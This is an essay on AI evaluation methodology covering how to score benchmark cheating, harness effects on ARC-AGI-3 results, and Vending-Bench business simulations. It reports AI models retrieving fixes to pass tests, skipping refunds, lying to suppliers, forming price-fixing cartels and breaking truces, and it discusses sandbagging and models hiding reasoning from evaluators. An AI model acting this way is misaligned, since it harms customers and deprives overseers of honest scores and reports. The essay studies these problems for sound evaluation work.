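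Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, succeeds honestly at three, fails honestly at two and cheats on five. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, which is right only if the model couldn't have done any of those five tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives 80%, which is right only if the model could have done all five. If evaluators detected all the cheating, the rate the model would have achieved without cheating should be between 30% and 80%.

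Leaving out the five cheating attempts gives 60%. This assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

A model that cheats on a task can sometimes solve it without cheating. Hyrax (2026) describes a study of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The model scored 87.1%, but Cursor found that 63% of its successes involved retrieving the fix from the project's history or the web. Counting those successes as failures would have left it with about 32%. When Cursor closed the project history and restricted internet access, the model still scored 73.0%, so it could apparently solve on its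 own about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved the fix.

The claim being tested determines whether exploiting the scorer counts as failure. It is a failure if the claim is about software engineering, because an employer who needs working software has little use for a program that only fools the tests. If the claim is about getting around security controls, the same behaviour may be direct evidence of the capability. OpenAI's models showed a dangerous ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July, whatever their score on the evaluation. Evaluators should therefore decide how cheating affects the score and also report it separately.

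METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgement, but the other scores may have similar problems, and a trend is poor evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Cursor did. Evaluators first have to find the loophole, usually by reading transcripts of what the model did. This takes time, and a model may conceal its cheating. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and it praised OpenAI for not training the model against that reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. Evaluators without this access are likely to miss more cheating.

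Sometimes a loophole affects too many tasks to fix easily. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may also help.

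### Which system the score describes

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, reported top scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is nearly the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

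| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness might have concluded that the model was bad at learning new games, when its main difficulty was keeping track of what it had learned.

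In July, OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting older messages instead of deleting them raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features, so a harness that lacks them can underestimate these models even if it was suitable for models trained without them.

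Which result to use depends on which system the claim is about. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do for customers who use it with OpenAI's own tools, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both, and says that even the near-perfect score doesn't prove Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals.

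News outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this comparison too, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, the difference between the models is 55 points. This is still a large improvement, but the other 37 points or so came from changing the harness.

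When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the best harness a user could plausibly build matters more than the standard one. Other companies may build better harnesses after the evaluation. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The company was testing its own product, so its result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

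A more powerful harness can also change what the test measures. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model built programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They are useful for judging what Astra could do with a computer, but less useful for comparing it with the human players, who had no such tools.

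Testing several harnesses is expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra at six levels of effort in two harnesses cost about $359,000 in total. Evaluators could use a standard harness to compare models, and search for a better one only when a model comes close to a threshold.

### When a model treats customers as simulated

When a customer in Vending-Bench 2 asked for a refund, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it "could reasonably skip [paying] it since customers are part of the simulation anyway", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Recognizing the test could raise the model's score, because money it doesn't refund stays in its account. A real shop that skipped refunds might lose customers.

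Earlier models were also dishonest, whether or not for the same reason. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 said refusing to pay refunds had saved hundreds of dollars over the year. The model also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by falsely claiming to buy exclusively from that company. A higher balance may therefore partly reflect a willingness to lie, which many owners wouldn't want in a manager.

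In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into an agreement to fix prices. In five later runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed such an agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both, so colluding didn't ensure a high score.

Andon Labs also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive but not strong. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. However, the share of its emails that were about coordinating was also more than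 twice as high.

Claude Opus 5 was no more trustworthy as a partner. It broke 11 truces with competitors, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

These results are difficult to apply to real businesses. A model that cheats simulated customers might treat real people fairly. The instructions can also encourage ruthless behaviour. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the Arena prompt included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. The results still aren't reassuring, because an agent that treats lying to simulated people as acceptable could mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

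Recognizing a simulation can also lower a model's score. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might contain, and it rejected one price-fixing agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". If the agreement would have been profitable, rejecting it cost the model money. The rejection is also weak evidence of honesty, since the model might collude if it expected no punishment.

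A more serious possibility is deliberate underperformance, often called *sandbagging*. A model that recognizes a test of a dangerous capability might do badly on purpose if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Concluding from its failure that it lacks the capability would then be a mistake, and better tools and clearer prompts might not correct it. Repeating the test wouldn't help either if the model held back every time.

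A model's reasoning can reveal that it has recognized a test, but Anthropic warns that models may also correctly identify their situation and act on it without saying so. Anthropic tries to measure how realistic a test is by comparing transcripts from the test with transcripts from real use. This can help evaluators remove obvious signs of a test, but a realistic transcript doesn't prove that the model mistook the test for real use.

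Copying a real business, as Andon Labs does, is another partial remedy. Petersson says it works especially well in the first few turns. When he asked an agent in a copy of the San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, the agent said it was running the real shop. The method requires a real business to copy, and the agent may notice more signs of simulation as the run continues.

### Keeping a proxy up to date

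Training a model on the proxy task can make deliberate underperformance harder. If the model still fails, that is good evidence of inability, but if it passes, it may only have learned the proxy. Evaluators can reduce this problem by training the model on some tasks and testing it on others that differ more than superficially. They should also report how the model does without the extra training, since most customers will use that version.

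Cleaner transcripts may not mean that a proxy has become more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour partly reassured METR because it was open enough for OpenAI to detect. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection. Testing before release can't settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Developers may be reluctant to give outsiders that access, and OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information.

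Evaluators therefore need to keep comparing proxies with real settings. In METR's earlier study, models scored 24 percentage points lower when software maintainers judged their work than when it was scored automatically. If a new model's automatic score were 10 points higher but the gap grew to 34 points, the new model would be no better by the maintainers' standard.

Checking every new model this way would take a lot of work, since maintainers have to review hundreds of code changes. It would be more practical to repeat the comparison when a developer changes its training methods or harness, or when a score rises unusually fast. Evaluators should include an older model each time, because the maintainers' standards may also have changed.
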